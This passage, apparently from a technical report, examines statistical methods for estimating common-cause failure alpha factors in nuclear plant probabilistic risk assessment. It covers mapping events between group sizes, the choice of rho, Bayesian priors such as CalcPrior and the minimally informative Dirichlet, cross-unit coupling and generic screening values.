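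## Mapping events to groups and plants unlike the original

Even an accurate impact vector describes only the group in which the event happened. The 1997 overhaul disabled two service-water pumps out of four, so its vector is [0, 1, 0, 0]. Before using this event for a plant with two such pumps, an analyst has to map it, which means converting its vector to the smaller group size. The analyst can't count it directly as a double failure, because the same mistake at the smaller plant might have disabled both pumps, one of them or neither.

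Events from groups of the right size need no conversion, but there are too few of them to use alone. Of the 268 common-cause events from 1997 to 2015, Ma and colleagues count 61 in groups of two, 39 in groups of three and 63 in groups of four, but only seven in groups of five, none of them complete. Mapping lets every event contribute to the estimate for every group size.

### From a larger group to a smaller one

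To map the overhaul to a two-pump plant, the analyst treats the two pumps as a random pair from the original four. Of the six possible pairs, four contain one failed pump, one contains both and one contains neither, so the probabilities of one, two and zero failures are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With zero failures, the smaller plant would have had no event to record, so the mapped vector is [2/3, 1/6].

The general rule is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting them back. If r of n components failed, the probability that a smaller group of l components would have had exactly k failures is

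C(r, k) × C(n − r, l − k) / C(n, l),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the overhaul, n = 4, r = 2 and l = 2, so the probability of a double failure is 1 × 1 / 6 and that of a single failure is 2 × 2 / 6. The same rule turns a triple failure in a group of four into [1/2, 1/2]. A failure of all four always becomes a failure of both.

The count of independent failures has to change too, because a smaller group has fewer components that can fail. The average group in the 1997–2015 data has about 5.23 components, so the 7,492.8 independent failures become 7,492.8 × 2 / 5.23, or about 2,865, for groups of two, and about 5,729 for groups of four.

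Pandey's *Statistical Analysis of Common Cause Failure Data*, a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, describes mapping down as largely deterministic, but the procedure depends on the symmetry assumption. The fuse that blew in 1999 affected both pumps on one side of a four-pump system. Under the symmetry assumption, the chance that one blown fuse would disable both pumps at a two-pump plant is 1/6. The actual chance is zero if the pumps are on separate fuses and close to 1 if they share one.

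### From a smaller group to a larger one

A two-pump plant provides no direct evidence about whether a third pump would have failed. Analysts fill this gap with the binomial failure rate model, in which a shared cause, or shock, reaches every component in the group. Each component then fails independently with probability ρ. The probability that a shock fails k of m components is C(m, k) × ρ^k × (1 − ρ)^(m − k).

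Mapping a complete failure of two components to a group of three requires an estimate of ρ, the probability that the third would also have failed. The mapped vector, which lists the probabilities of one, two and three failures, is [0, 1 − ρ, ρ], or [0, 0.5, 0.5] if ρ is 0.5. In a group of four, both extra components would have to fail for the event to be complete, so the probability of a complete failure is ρ², or 0.25 for the same ρ.

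Some shocks to a larger group would not show up in a smaller one. If pumps A and B are the observed pair in an imagined group of four, the two-pump plant's records would omit a shock that fails only C and D. Ma and colleagues derive a general formula that allows for such cases. Five of the six possible pairs include A or B, so the formula multiplies the number of double failures by 6/5. At ρ = 0.5, a complete failure of a pair then counts as 0.30 of a double failure in a group of four, whereas the standard table, as Pandey reproduces it, gives 0.25. Ma and colleagues think the table contains an error, but both versions produce the same expected total if the binomial model holds, so the discrepancy matters much less than the value of ρ.

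A lethal shock is a cause that would fail every component in a group of any size. Events caused by lethal shocks map unchanged, so a complete failure of two pumps counts as one complete failure of three pumps, or of eight. The mapping uses ρ only for non-lethal shocks. But when both pumps in a pair fail, the outcome looks the same for either kind of shock, so the coder has to decide from the cause alone whether a third pump could have survived. Coders marked only three events from 1997 to 2015 as lethal, all in groups of two.

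How a single event is mapped can change an estimate substantially. Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023), in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, tested this with the one lethal shock among the pump events, first treating it like any other complete event and then adding it unchanged to every group size. The second treatment raised α4 from 9.5E-4 to 1.39E-3 for groups of four pumps, and raised α8 sevenfold, from 3.4E-5 to 2.4E-4, for groups of eight.

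### The value of ρ

The NRC's analysts originally recommended a maximum of 0.85 for ρ. In their 2003 update of the parameter estimates, they found this very conservative and lowered it to 0.50, but the 2007 coding guide kept the 0.85 maximum in its own method for estimating ρ.

The relative difference grows with the number of components the analyst has to imagine. When a complete failure of a pair is mapped to a group of three, it contributes 0.85 of a complete failure under the old maximum and 0.5 under the new one. For a group of four, the contributions are 0.72 and 0.25. For a group of eight, all six extra components must fail, so the contributions are 0.38 and 0.016, a factor of 24 apart.

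The published averages followed the same pattern. Between the NRC's 1998 guidelines and the 2003 update, the average α2 for pairs fell by a third, from 0.047 to 0.031. The average α4 for groups of four fell fivefold, from 0.0186 to 0.0037, and the average α8 for groups of eight fell by a factor of about 66, from 0.0091 to 0.00014. The lower ρ can't explain all of this, because the update also replaced data from 1980–1995 with data from 1985–2003. But plant improvements alone would probably not have made the fall so much steeper for large groups.

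### A fitted curve for complete events

For a given group size, mapping can produce more complete events than plants recorded. The 1997–2015 data contain 56 complete events, of which 34 happened in groups of two, 12 in groups of three and 10 in larger groups. When these are mapped to groups of three, the 10 from larger groups each still count as one complete event, and the 34 from groups of two add 34 × 0.5 = 17. The total is 27 converted events, compared with the 12 that actually happened in groups of three.

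Ma and colleagues think that unease about these "pseudo" events is probably why INL's procedure for generic estimates treats complete events differently, though they could not find a documented reason. The procedure maps only the partial events. For the complete ones it fits a curve to P(m), the fraction of common-cause events in groups of size m that are complete:

ln[P(m) / (1 − P(m))] = a + b × (1 − e^(−m)).

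The fitted fraction is 51% for groups of two, 30% for groups of three and 17% for groups of four, and it levels off near 7% for larger groups. Multiplying each fraction by the number of events recorded in groups of that size gives an estimated number of complete events. The last column of the table below shows these estimates, next to the numbers that mapping would give.

| Group size | Complete events recorded | With larger groups mapped down | With smaller groups also mapped up, ρ = 0.5 | Fitted curve |
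|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 56 | 56 | 31.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 39 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 24.5 | 10.8 |

The choice of method strongly affects the alpha factors in the pump example. The average α2 of 0.0205 uses the curve's 31.1 complete events, and using all 56 would raise it to about 0.028. The average α4 of 0.0025 would rise to about 0.0048 with mapping at ρ = 0.5 and, even without remapping the partial events, to about 0.008 at ρ = 0.85. With that last value, the estimated probability that one cause fails all four pumps would be about 8E-5 instead of 2.5E-5, from the same events.

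Using the curve avoids the doubtful step of mapping up, but it also leaves out the most reliable conversion, mapping complete events down to smaller groups. A cause that fails all four pumps in a group would fail any two of them, so there is little reason to exclude the 22 complete events in larger groups from the count for pairs. The curve also gives inconsistent estimates of 0.8 complete events for groups of five and 3.0 for groups of six, although any cause that fails six pumps also fails every set of five among them. The inconsistency arises because the procedure multiplies a smooth fraction by very uneven numbers of events, seven for groups of five and 35 for groups of six.

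Few data points support the curve. Only six group sizes had any complete events, and the four largest sizes among them had two, five, two and one events. For events with environmental causes, the fit gave negative probabilities in the larger groups, and Ma and colleagues had to adjust it by hand.

The problem is worse for a single type of equipment. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve for pumps to only two points: 7 complete events out of 17 in groups of two, and 2 out of 12 in groups of three. A curve with two adjustable constants can fit any two such points, so the good fit is no evidence that the curve has the right shape. There were also 14 pump events in groups of four, none of them complete, but they left these out of the fit because the logarithm in the formula is undefined when P is zero. They then used the curve to estimate 1.6 complete events in groups of four, which make up about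 two-thirds of the numerator of α4 for pumps.

### Objections to mapping up

J. K. Vaurio of Lappeenranta University of Technology has criticised mapping up since at least 1999. According to Pandey, Vaurio objects that no single ρ could reasonably apply to every group size and every event. The 1997–2015 counts support this. If each recorded event failed at least two components, the binomial model predicts the number of complete events in each group size.

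| Group size | Common-cause events | Complete events recorded | Complete events expected at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 12 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 63 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 35 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 32 | 2 | 0.1 |

The calculation is rough because some partial events may not have been joint failures. Even so, no other value of ρ fits much better. Matching the five complete events in groups of six would require a ρ of about 0.72, but the model would then predict 18 complete events in groups of four, and plants recorded two.

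Events in groups of two can't be used to estimate ρ, because an event counts as a common-cause failure only if at least two components fail, and in a group of two that means both, whatever ρ is. The method that Ma and colleagues propose for estimating ρ therefore uses only groups of three or more. But 34 of the 56 complete events come from groups of two, so most of the events that need mapping up provide no information about how to map them.

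Vaurio's alternative is a separate probability for each added component, calculated from the alpha factors of the two group sizes. When the joint failures are a small share of all events, the probability that a cause which fails all n components would also fail one more is roughly

[(n + 1) / n] × (α_(n+1) for the larger group) / (α_n for the smaller group).

On the averages for 1997–2015, this gives 0.34 for a third component and 0.71 for a fourth. Pandey considers the approach more sensible than a single ρ because it depends less on expert judgement. But the formula requires the alpha factor for the larger group, which is what an analyst mapping up is trying to find, so it can smooth existing estimates for several group sizes but can't replace missing data. It also lets the probability vary only with group size, although the cause of the failures probably matters at least as much. For example,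 wind-driven debris may well clog six strainers at once, while a worn relay may affect only two of four generators.

Mapping up also uses the binomial model for only part of the calculation. An accurate model would let analysts estimate ρ and the frequency of shocks once and calculate every joint probability directly, without alpha factors. If the model isn't good enough for that, it is hard to see why they should trust it to predict whether the additional pumps in a larger group would have failed.

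Ma and colleagues defend mapping as a reasonable way to treat scarce data and point out that any other method would bring its own uncertainty. After nearly thirty years of mapping, they also recommend looking for alternatives and checking how much the choice of method changes the results. Their defence is fairly convincing when the two groups are close in size. If the true ρ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the contribution of a pair to complete failures in a group of three is uncertain by a factor of a little over two, no worse than many other uncertainties in the estimate. For a group of eight, the same range gives a factor of about 160, so the result mostly reflects the choice of ρ.

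Dividing the data more finely makes these problems worse. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, warn that splitting sparse events by system and by cause increases the influence of mapping up, the coders' subjective scores, and the prior distribution, which is the starting estimate that analysts update with data.

### Discounting events for a plant's defences

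Plants also differ in their defences and surroundings. An analyst can allow for this with an applicability factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that an event at another plant could happen at the plant under study. The analyst multiplies the event's impact vector by this factor before adding it to the counts.

An analyst might give the wind-driven debris event of 2003 a factor of 0.1 for a plant that draws its water from a sheltered pond, so the event would count as a tenth of a triple failure. The design problem that stopped four drain valves from closing in 2001 might get a factor of 1 at a plant with the same valves and close to 0 at a plant with a different design.

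With so few joint failures, one such choice can determine the estimate. Applying a factor of 0.5 to the only double failure in Degonish's diesel data would cut α2 from 0.0068 to 0.0034.

This reduction is justified only if the analyst reviews the single failures in the same way. Better maintenance that would have prevented the double failure would probably also have prevented some of the single ones, so discounting only the double failure makes α2 too low. Analysts are tempted to skip the 145 or so single failures because reviewing them takes far more work than reviewing one double failure.

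Applicability factors also can't exceed 1, so the review can reduce an event's weight but never increase it. An analyst can find reasons why some events at other plants couldn't happen at the plant being assessed, but the pool contains no reports of hazards that exist only at that plant and haven't yet caused a failure. Even if each discount is well argued, the overall estimate could still be too low.

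For some hazards, Wishart and colleagues recommend removing the events from the pool instead of discounting them. They count 21 common-cause events from extreme environmental stress between 2006 and 2020, against 63.6 independent failures with the same cause. The resulting α2 is 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. They prefer to model these failures as consequences of the storm or mass of debris that triggers them, using the conditions at each site. This would remove the need to guess how well one plant's intake represents another's, but it would require building the site models.

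### Which components share a group

Analysts face similar questions within a single site. The industry's PRA standard requires them to consider coupling factors when they form component groups, but they have had no guidance on how different two components must be to belong in separate groups. Because modellers wanted to avoid underestimating joint failures, some of the NRC's plant models contain overlapping groups, which can count the same shared causes twice.

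In 2025, the NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* proposed a simpler rule, which puts redundant components in one group if the model takes their individual failure rates from the same data. One plant had two emergency diesel generators and a third generator, of a different make, for station blackouts, when the plant loses both its ordinary and emergency AC power. Its model had one group with all three generators and another with just the two emergency ones. Under the new rule, only the second group remains, because the blackout generator has its own failure data.

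This removes the double-counting but also sets the probability of a shared failure between the blackout generator and the other two to zero. The NRC concedes that the rule is not conservative here, since the same crew may well maintain all three. It advises analysts to treat the omission as an uncertainty in their results.

### Failures that reach a second reactor

At some sites, operators can connect one reactor unit's diesel generators to the other unit. A model of such a site may include a group of four generators, two from each unit. Until recently, these models used the alpha factors for four generators at a single unit, which assumes that a shared cause spreads between units as easily as within one.

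The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found ten that affected similar components at two units of the same site. Three of the ten were complete common-cause failures, and six involved strainers. The NRC concluded that coupling between units is usually weaker than coupling within a unit. Until better estimates are available, it multiplies each alpha factor from α2 up by 0.1 for cross-unit groups and raises α1 so that the factors still add up to one. For four diesel generators failing to run, this reduces α4 from 1.54E-3 to 1.54E-4 and the probability of losing all four to one cause from 4.6E-5 to 4.6E-6.

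Ten events out of 341 is about 3%, but the true fraction is probably higher, which leaves less margin below the factor of 0.1. The 341 presumably include events at sites with only one reactor, where no second unit could have failed. The review could also miss a cause that failed one component at each unit, because neither failure would appear in the database as a common-cause event.

The fraction also varies with the equipment. Two of the five events in which debris bypassed a strainer crossed between units, as did one of the nine battery-charger events, and the NRC tells analysts to use a factor of at least 0.2 for these. It accepts that certain environmental causes, such as ice or marine life, could couple strainers and pumps at neighbouring units as strongly as those within one unit, but judges that strainers are probably still less strongly coupled between units overall. One of the ten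 events in which diesel generators failed to run also crossed between units. Extreme environmental conditions caused that event, in April 2003, so the NRC excludes it from its ordinary parameter estimates.

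## Priors and Bayesian updating with few events

After scoring and mapping, an analyst may have very little evidence about one kind of equipment. When converted to groups of two, the American record for 2006 to 2020 comes to 1.35 double failures for motor-driven pumps failing to start and about 0.05 for safety valves failing to open. If analysts divided these counts by the total number of failures, one new event could double an estimate, and equipment with no joint failures would get an alpha factor of zero. To avoid this, they start from a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the alpha factor, and use Bayes' theorem to update it with the recorded events.

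### Priors as imagined events

The usual prior for a single fraction, such as α2 in a group of two, is a beta distribution. The two parameters of Beta(a, b) work like counts of imagined earlier events, where a is the number of double failures and b is the number of single failures. The mean, a / (a + b), is the fraction of imagined events that are double failures. To update the prior, the analyst adds the real counts to the imagined ones. If the record contains x double failures and y single failures, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + x, b + y).

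The prior weight is the total number of imagined events, a + b, and it determines how far real events can move the estimate. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(10, 990) both have a mean of 0.01, but their weights are 100 and 1,000. Suppose a plant records 20 failures, one of them double. With a prior weight of 100, the estimate rises to 2/120, or 0.017. With a weight of 1,000, it rises only to 11/1,020, or 0.011.

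Larger groups have several alpha factors, which must add up to one. Analysts then use a Dirichlet distribution, with one imagined count, θ_k, for each possible number of failed components. The prior weight is the sum of these counts, and analysts still update by adding the observed counts to the imagined ones. The table below shows this update for groups of four motor-driven pumps, using a prior that Zhang and colleagues built from pump failures.

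| Components failed | Imagined events | Recorded failures to start, 2006–2020 | Total | Posterior mean of α_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 288.27 | 475.27 | 0.991 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 2.49 | 0.0052 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.0015 |

Under a Dirichlet distribution, each alpha factor on its own has a beta distribution, but the factors are not independent, because they sum to 1 and a higher α2 means a lower total for the others. This dependence hardly matters in practice for common-cause failure, because joint failures are so rare that a change in one of their factors barely affects the others. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of the combined share of all multiple failures in groups of eight, with and without the dependence, and the results differed by less than 1%.

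### Building an industry prior in seven steps

The imagined events come from real ones. The NRC's 1998 guidelines listed several ways to turn industry data into a prior and used one based on mapping, but they didn't give the details. When Ma and colleagues set out to reconstruct the method, the best description they could find was a white paper from January 2010, which has seven steps. Zhang and colleagues followed these steps for pumps, using data from 1997 to 2015. For groups of two, the calculation goes as follows:

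1. Count the partial and complete events in groups of each size. Pumps had 38 partial events and 9 complete ones, along with 1,906 independent failures.
2. Map the partial events to the target group size. In groups of two they amount to 28.12 single failures and 6.83 double failures.
3. Fit the curve for complete events. For groups of two it gives a fraction of 41%.
4. Add the estimated number of complete events to the mapped count. For the 17 events in groups of two, this adds 7.00 and brings the double failures to 13.83.
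5. Divide each count by the total number of failures. After scaling the independent failures to groups of two, the total is 1,228.5, so the mean of α2 is 0.01125.
6. Find a prior distribution with this mean. INL does this with a program called CalcPrior, which gives Beta(0.483, 42.5).
7. Check the mean of the prior against step 5. Here 0.483 / 42.98 is 0.0112, as it should be.

Step 6 deliberately discounts the evidence by reducing 1,228 mapped failures to a prior weight of 43, so each failure counts for about 3.5% of an event. Without this discount, the prior on α2 would be so narrow that the dozens of failures a particular type of pump might add could hardly change the estimate.

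A correctly derived prior can still go unused. Ma and colleagues compared the priors printed in the NRC's periodic updates with the ones stored in its software. From 2007 to 2015, the updates listed a prior with a mean α2 of 0.0257, but the software still used the 2005 version, whose mean was 0.0406. The values were hard-coded, so publishing new ones didn't change them. The software's mean was therefore 58% too high, and most of that error would have carried into the published estimates for equipment with almost no data, though little of it would have remained where data were plentiful.

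### Updating the estimate for motor-driven pumps

The data for motor-driven pumps failing to start come from the 2020 update by Ma and Kvarfordt. In groups of two, they consist of 143.12 independent failures, 1.80 single failures from common-cause events and 1.35 double failures. (The 1.80 arises because some of the shared causes would have failed only one pump of a pair.) Starting from the pump prior, Beta(0.483, 42.5), the update is

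a = 0.483 + 1.35 = 1.83

b = 42.5 + 143.12 + 1.80 = 187.42

mean of α2 = 1.83 / (1.83 + 187.42) = 0.0097.

The data alone would give 1.35 / 146.27, or 0.0092, and the prior alone 0.0112. The posterior, 0.0097, is closer to the data estimate because the prior supplies only 43 of the 189 events, or 23%. In the two-pump example at the start, replacing the average α2 of 0.0205 with 0.0097 would cut the common-cause term from 2.05E-4 to about 9.7E-5, roughly the probability that both pumps fail by coincidence.

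The update also narrows the range of plausible values. The central 90% of the prior runs from about 4E-5 to 0.044, a factor of more than 1,000, while the central 90% of the posterior runs from about 0.0015 to 0.024, a factor of about 15. The posterior range covers only the uncertainty from having few events. Uncertainty about how analysts scored or mapped those events would widen it.

An analyst could instead use the generic prior, which pools all types of equipment. For groups of two, Ma and colleagues give it as Beta(0.469, 22.4), with a mean of 0.0205. The posterior mean from the same data is then (0.469 + 1.35) / 169.1, or 0.0108. The generic prior's mean is 83% higher than the pump prior's, but the posterior mean is only 11% higher.

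The choice of prior matters more for auxiliary feedwater pumps, a smaller set that supplies a reactor's steam generators when the normal water supply fails. The published parameters imply one double failure and about 16 single failures for these pumps in groups of two. Those counts alone would give an α2 of 0.058. The estimate is 0.037 with the generic prior and 0.025 with the pump prior.

The pump prior's lower mean explains less than half of the difference between these two estimates. Combining that mean with the generic prior's weight of 23 would give 0.031. The rest of the drop, from 0.031 to 0.025, comes from the pump prior's weight, which is nearly twice the generic prior's and so makes the one recorded double failure count for less.

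### When the record is nearly empty

For safety valves failing to open, the estimate of α2 depends almost entirely on the prior because there are so few data. In groups of two, the data add about 0.05 of a double failure and 0.66 of a single failure, less than one event in total. The estimate is 0.0220 with the generic prior and 0.0373 with a prior built from valve failures, an increase of 69%. The valve prior's mean, 0.0354, is 73% above the generic prior's mean, so nearly all of the difference between the priors carries over to the estimates.

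An analyst who looks up α2 for safety valves gets the average for all valves, with little change. Only four of the 123 common-cause events behind the valve prior involved safety valves of this type. The average may still be the best estimate available, but readers who see it in a table of safety-valve parameters could easily assume that it was measured for safety valves.

For motor-operated valves, the prior strongly affects the estimate of α2 even though the record is large. The record for groups of two contains about 176 failures but only about 0.25 of a double failure, so the data alone would give 0.0014. The valve prior gives 0.0037 and the generic prior gives 0.0036. Both estimates are about 2.6 times higher than the data alone would give because each prior adds the equivalent of nearly half a double failure (0.44 for valves and 0.47 for the generic prior), which is more than the record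 contains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prior has little influence when evidence is abundant. That is true of the choice between these two priors, but a sensitivity test that compares only them would not detect how much both raise the estimate.

### Where the half event comes from

The half event comes from noninformative priors, which are meant to affect the result as little as possible. For a single fraction, the standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds half an event of each kind. This works well when the data contain a moderate number of joint failures. But if a record has 100 single failures and no double ones, the Jeffreys prior gives an α2 of 0.5 / 101, or about 0.005, which would be about 50 times too high if the true value were 1E-4.

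The constrained noninformative prior deals with this by fixing the mean at a value taken from industry data and otherwise leaving the distribution as wide as possible. In the simplified form that Zhang and colleagues use, the prior for an alpha factor with mean μ below one half is

a = 0.5, b = 0.5 × (1 − μ) / μ.

The formula keeps the half event from the Jeffreys prior and adds enough imagined single failures to bring the mean down to μ. For pumps in groups of two, μ is 0.01125 and the formula gives Beta(0.5, 43.9), close to CalcPrior's Beta(0.483, 42.5).

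The prior weight is then about 0.5 / μ, so it depends on how rare joint failures appear to be, not on how much evidence there is. The generator prior rests on 15 common-cause events and has a weight of 62 in groups of two, while the strainer prior rests on 51 events and has a weight of 3.6. The pump prior rests on 47 events but has about twice the weight of the generic prior, which rests on 268. This is why the estimate for auxiliary feedwater pumps fell so much under the pump prior.

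It is odd for a prior to carry more weight when it rests on fewer events, but the method still responds sensibly to new data. The prior always contributes about half a joint failure to the numerator, so one real joint failure roughly triples it, however rare the industry data made such failures seem. A short record that includes a joint failure can therefore raise the estimate quickly, while a record without one must be long compared with 0.5 / μ to lower the estimate much.

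The method also treats the mean as known, which is hard to justify for large groups. Plants recorded no complete pump failure in any group larger than three. Mapping and curve-fitting the pump data give 0.163 of a complete failure in groups of eight, out of 4,813 failures, so the mean of α8 is 3.4E-5. Zhang and colleagues accept that this mean is not a known value and could have a large relative error, but call it the best they can do.

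### Prior weights for groups of eight

Constrained priors for individual alpha factors can't be combined directly into a Dirichlet distribution, because all the factors in a Dirichlet share one prior weight and each constrained prior has its own. For pumps in groups of eight, the weight is about 63 for α1, 186 for α2 and well over 10,000 for α8. An analyst therefore has to choose one weight for the whole group, and Zhang and colleagues compare three choices.

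The table shows their figures and an invented example in which an analyst updates each prior with 500 new failures in groups of eight.

| Prior | Prior weight | Imagined complete failures | α8 if none of the 500 is complete | α8 if one of the 500 is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mapped counts | 4,813 | 0.163 | 3.1E-5 | 2.2E-4 |
| CalcPrior | 875 | 0.030 | 2.2E-5 | 7.5E-4 |
| Minimally informative Dirichlet | 74 | 0.0022 | 3.8E-6 | 1.7E-3 |

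All three priors start with nearly the same mean for α8, about 3E-5, but data change their estimates by very different amounts. The minimally informative prior gives an estimate eight times higher than the raw-count prior does if one complete failure occurs, and eight times lower if none occurs. So a light prior is not consistently more or less cautious than a heavy one.

CalcPrior, the program INL used for both the pump prior and the generic prior, multiplies every raw count for groups of eight by about 0.18. Corwin Atwood wrote in an appendix to Zhang and colleagues' report that the basis for this scaling "is unknown". INL itself developed the program in the early 2000s and later rewrote it in a modern language to produce the 1997–2015 priors.

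CalcPrior may set its weight by taking the geometric mean of the weights that the separate constrained priors for α2 and above would have. In the published numbers for pumps, its weight is within about 3% of that mean for every group size from two to eight. In groups of four, for example, the separate weights are about 62, 212 and 527. Their geometric mean is 191, and CalcPrior's weight is 189. This rule would also fit the brief description in the NRC's 1998 guidelines, which mentions combining several estimates into an "effective estimate". The match doesn't prove that the program works this way or explain why anyone would have chosen this rule.

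If the explanation is right, 0.18 is what the rule produces for pumps in groups of eight, not a discount that someone selected. The corresponding figure is 0.035 for groups of two and 0.46 for groups of sixteen, where the prior weight reaches 4,445. Yet none of the 47 pump events occurred in a group larger than eight. The alpha factors for complete or nearly complete failure of very large groups have tiny means, mainly because of the value of ρ used in mapping, and these means give the prior a large weight. An assumption about ρ thus lowers the estimate and also makes it harder for new events to correct it.

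Zhang and colleagues' test with the one lethal pump shock fits this pattern. It raised the mean of α8 and also cut the prior weight for groups of eight from 875 to 660, although the number of events had not changed.

### The minimally informative Dirichlet

The minimally informative Dirichlet has a documented basis. Kelly and Atwood proposed it in 2011. The analyst first works out the mean and variance that each alpha factor would have under its own constrained prior. A computer then searches for the Dirichlet distribution that comes closest to all of them, by minimising

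Σ [(μ_target,k − μ_k)² + (σ²_target,k − σ²_k)²],

where μ_k and σ²_k are the mean and variance of α_k under the Dirichlet, and the targets come from the constrained priors. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as the generic choice because of this theoretical basis, and they reported in 2023 that INL was revising CalcPrior to use it.

It fits the rarest failures poorly, however. The target variance for α8 is only about 2E-9, so even a large relative error adds almost nothing to the sum being minimised. The more common outcomes determine the fit, and α8's variance ends up about 200 times its target. Zhang and colleagues note that the variances can be off by as much as two orders of magnitude, but don't consider this a problem because the absolute numbers are so small. But for a plant with eight redundant components, α8 determines the probability of losing all of them.

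The name "minimally informative" can also mislead, because the prior is quite informative about α8. It includes the equivalent of only 0.0022 of a complete failure, so it puts about 98% of its probability on values of α8 below one in a million, even though its mean is 30 times higher than that. It is minimally informative only in the sense that data can quickly overturn it. A single complete failure raises the estimate by a factor of about 450, compared with 35 under CalcPrior and 7 under the raw counts. An analyst using this prior would report an extremely low probability of losing all eight components until the first such failure, and a fairly high one immediately afterwards.

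### Using the same events in the prior and the data

Bayes' theorem assumes that the prior and the new data are separate pieces of evidence. The American estimates don't meet this condition. The priors use events from 1997 to 2015 and the updates use events from 2006 to 2020, so an event from 2006 to 2015 can appear in both.

The overlap covers most of the data. The totals from Ma and colleagues imply roughly 156 common-cause events for 2006 to 2020, of which about 134 date from before 2016. Only about 22 events, or one in seven, are strictly new evidence.

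Counting an event twice makes the posterior too narrow and gives the event too much influence on the mean. INL's own staff objected to a similar practice when they reviewed a different set of priors for the NRC. They found that the developers had used the posterior to modify the prior, and they listed the resulting "lack of independence" among the errors that made those priors unfit for risk assessment.

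Zhang and colleagues state both date ranges in their introduction but don't defend the overlap. They chose the 1997–2015 data to compare their results with the existing generic priors. In their 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues discuss several problems facing future estimates but don't mention the overlap.

Counting the same events in both the prior and the data is a minor problem for the pump estimate of 0.0097. CalcPrior reduces 1,228 pump failures to a weight of 43 in groups of two, so an event that appears in both places counts as about 1.035 events. Many of the events in the prior are also not in the data, because the prior covers all pump failures while the data in the example cover only motor-driven pumps failing to start. Double counting becomes more serious as group size increases, with a shared event counting as about 1.18 events in groups of eight and 1.46 in groups of sixteen.

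The age of the events in the prior probably matters more. Idaho National Laboratory uses a 15-year window to keep its estimates recent, but the prior covers 1997 to 2015, and about 65% of the events in that period happened before 2006, when joint failures were several times more common. This has little effect where the recent record is long, but where it is nearly empty, as with safety valves, the estimate mostly describes plants as they were between 1997 and 2015, although it appears in a table for 2006 to 2020.

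INL could remove the overlap by building the prior from 1997–2005 events alone, but the prior would then rest on even older data. Another option, listed in the 1998 guidelines, is a hierarchical model. It estimates the spread of alpha factors across plants or types of equipment together with the factors themselves, so each event enters the calculation once. The data would also determine the prior weight. The less alpha factors varied between types of equipment, the more weight the pool would get in each estimate. But the model needs enough joint failures to measure that variation, and many types of equipment have fewer than one.

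The overlap between the prior and the data will shrink if INL keeps the 1997–2015 priors for its next update. About 51 of the 89 events expected for 2011 to 2025 would then appear in both.

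## Generic parameter values and how much they vary

Analysts estimate a generic value from pooled industry data and use it where a plant has too few events of its own. They use generic values to set the means of the priors just described, to fill gaps in a model, and to screen out joint failures too unlikely to matter.

The NRC has no common-cause parameters for station blackout generators, so it tells analysts to use the generic ones when a site has more than one such generator. Those parameters come mostly from other equipment. Zhang and colleagues sorted 269 common-cause events from 1997 to 2015 by type of equipment (the database had changed slightly since the earlier count of 268). Only 15 involved generators, while 123 involved valves. Emergency diesel generators look like a closer match, and their average α2 is less than half the generic value.

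### Screening values

In screening, the analyst multiplies Q by a rough factor to get the probability that one cause fails the whole group, then checks whether the plant's calculated risk changes noticeably. If it doesn't, the analyst can skip the detailed work. The NRC's 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, give these factors for groups in which one working component is enough:

| Components needed | Staggered testing | Simultaneous testing |
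|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The two columns describe the same failures. For a pair, the conversion for simultaneous testing turns an α2 of 0.05 into 2 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 0.095, which rounds to 0.10.

For four pumps with Q = 0.01 and staggered testing, the screening value gives 0.02 × 0.01 = 2E-4, eight times the 2.5E-5 from the current average α4. An analyst who finds that even 2E-4 makes no difference to the plant's risk can safely stop there, provided the screening value is higher than the true one.

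The screening values are close to the industry average for 1980–1995. Ma and colleagues list the average alpha factors from the same 1998 guidelines, and for complete failure of groups of two, three and four they are 0.047, 0.026 and 0.019, which round to the three screening values for staggered testing. The screening values seem conservative today mainly because the published averages have since fallen.

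An average value understates the risk for equipment that is much worse than average. For travelling screens, the moving mesh panels that filter a plant's intake water, Zhang and colleagues estimate an α2 of 0.271 in groups of two and an α4 of 0.057 in groups of four. Screening values of 0.05 and 0.02 would understate the chance of losing every screen by a factor of more than five for a pair and nearly three for a group of four.

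### Why the averages fell

The next table shows the generic means in each set of priors that Ma and colleagues list, including their own for 1997–2015.

| Years of data | α2, groups of two | α4, groups of four | α4 divided by α2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | 0.0470 | 0.0186 | 0.40 |
| 1985–2003 | 0.0309 | 0.0037 | 0.12 |
| 1991–2005 | 0.0406 | 0.0046 | 0.11 |
| 1991–2007 | 0.0257 | 0.0030 | 0.12 |
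| 1995–2005 | 0.0175 | 0.0038 | 0.22 |
| 1997–2015 | 0.0205 | 0.0025 | 0.12 |

α2 fell by a factor of 2.3 and α4 by a factor of 7.4 from the first row to the last. Common-cause events became much rarer, but this alone doesn't show that improvements at the plants lowered the alpha factors. An alpha factor is a share of all failures, so it stays the same if plants prevent single and joint failures equally well. When INL moved the starting year from 1985 to 1991, it dropped many common-cause events, yet α2 rose from 0.0309 to 0.0406.

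Some of the changes are too large for new data to explain. α2 fell from 0.0406 to 0.0257 when INL added 2006 and 2007 to the 1991–2005 data. Even if no pair of components failed together in those two years, diluting α2 that much would have required 58% as many failures as in the previous fifteen years, or more than four times as many per year. INL must have changed something else between the two estimates, perhaps the coding of events, the count of independent failures or the calculation.

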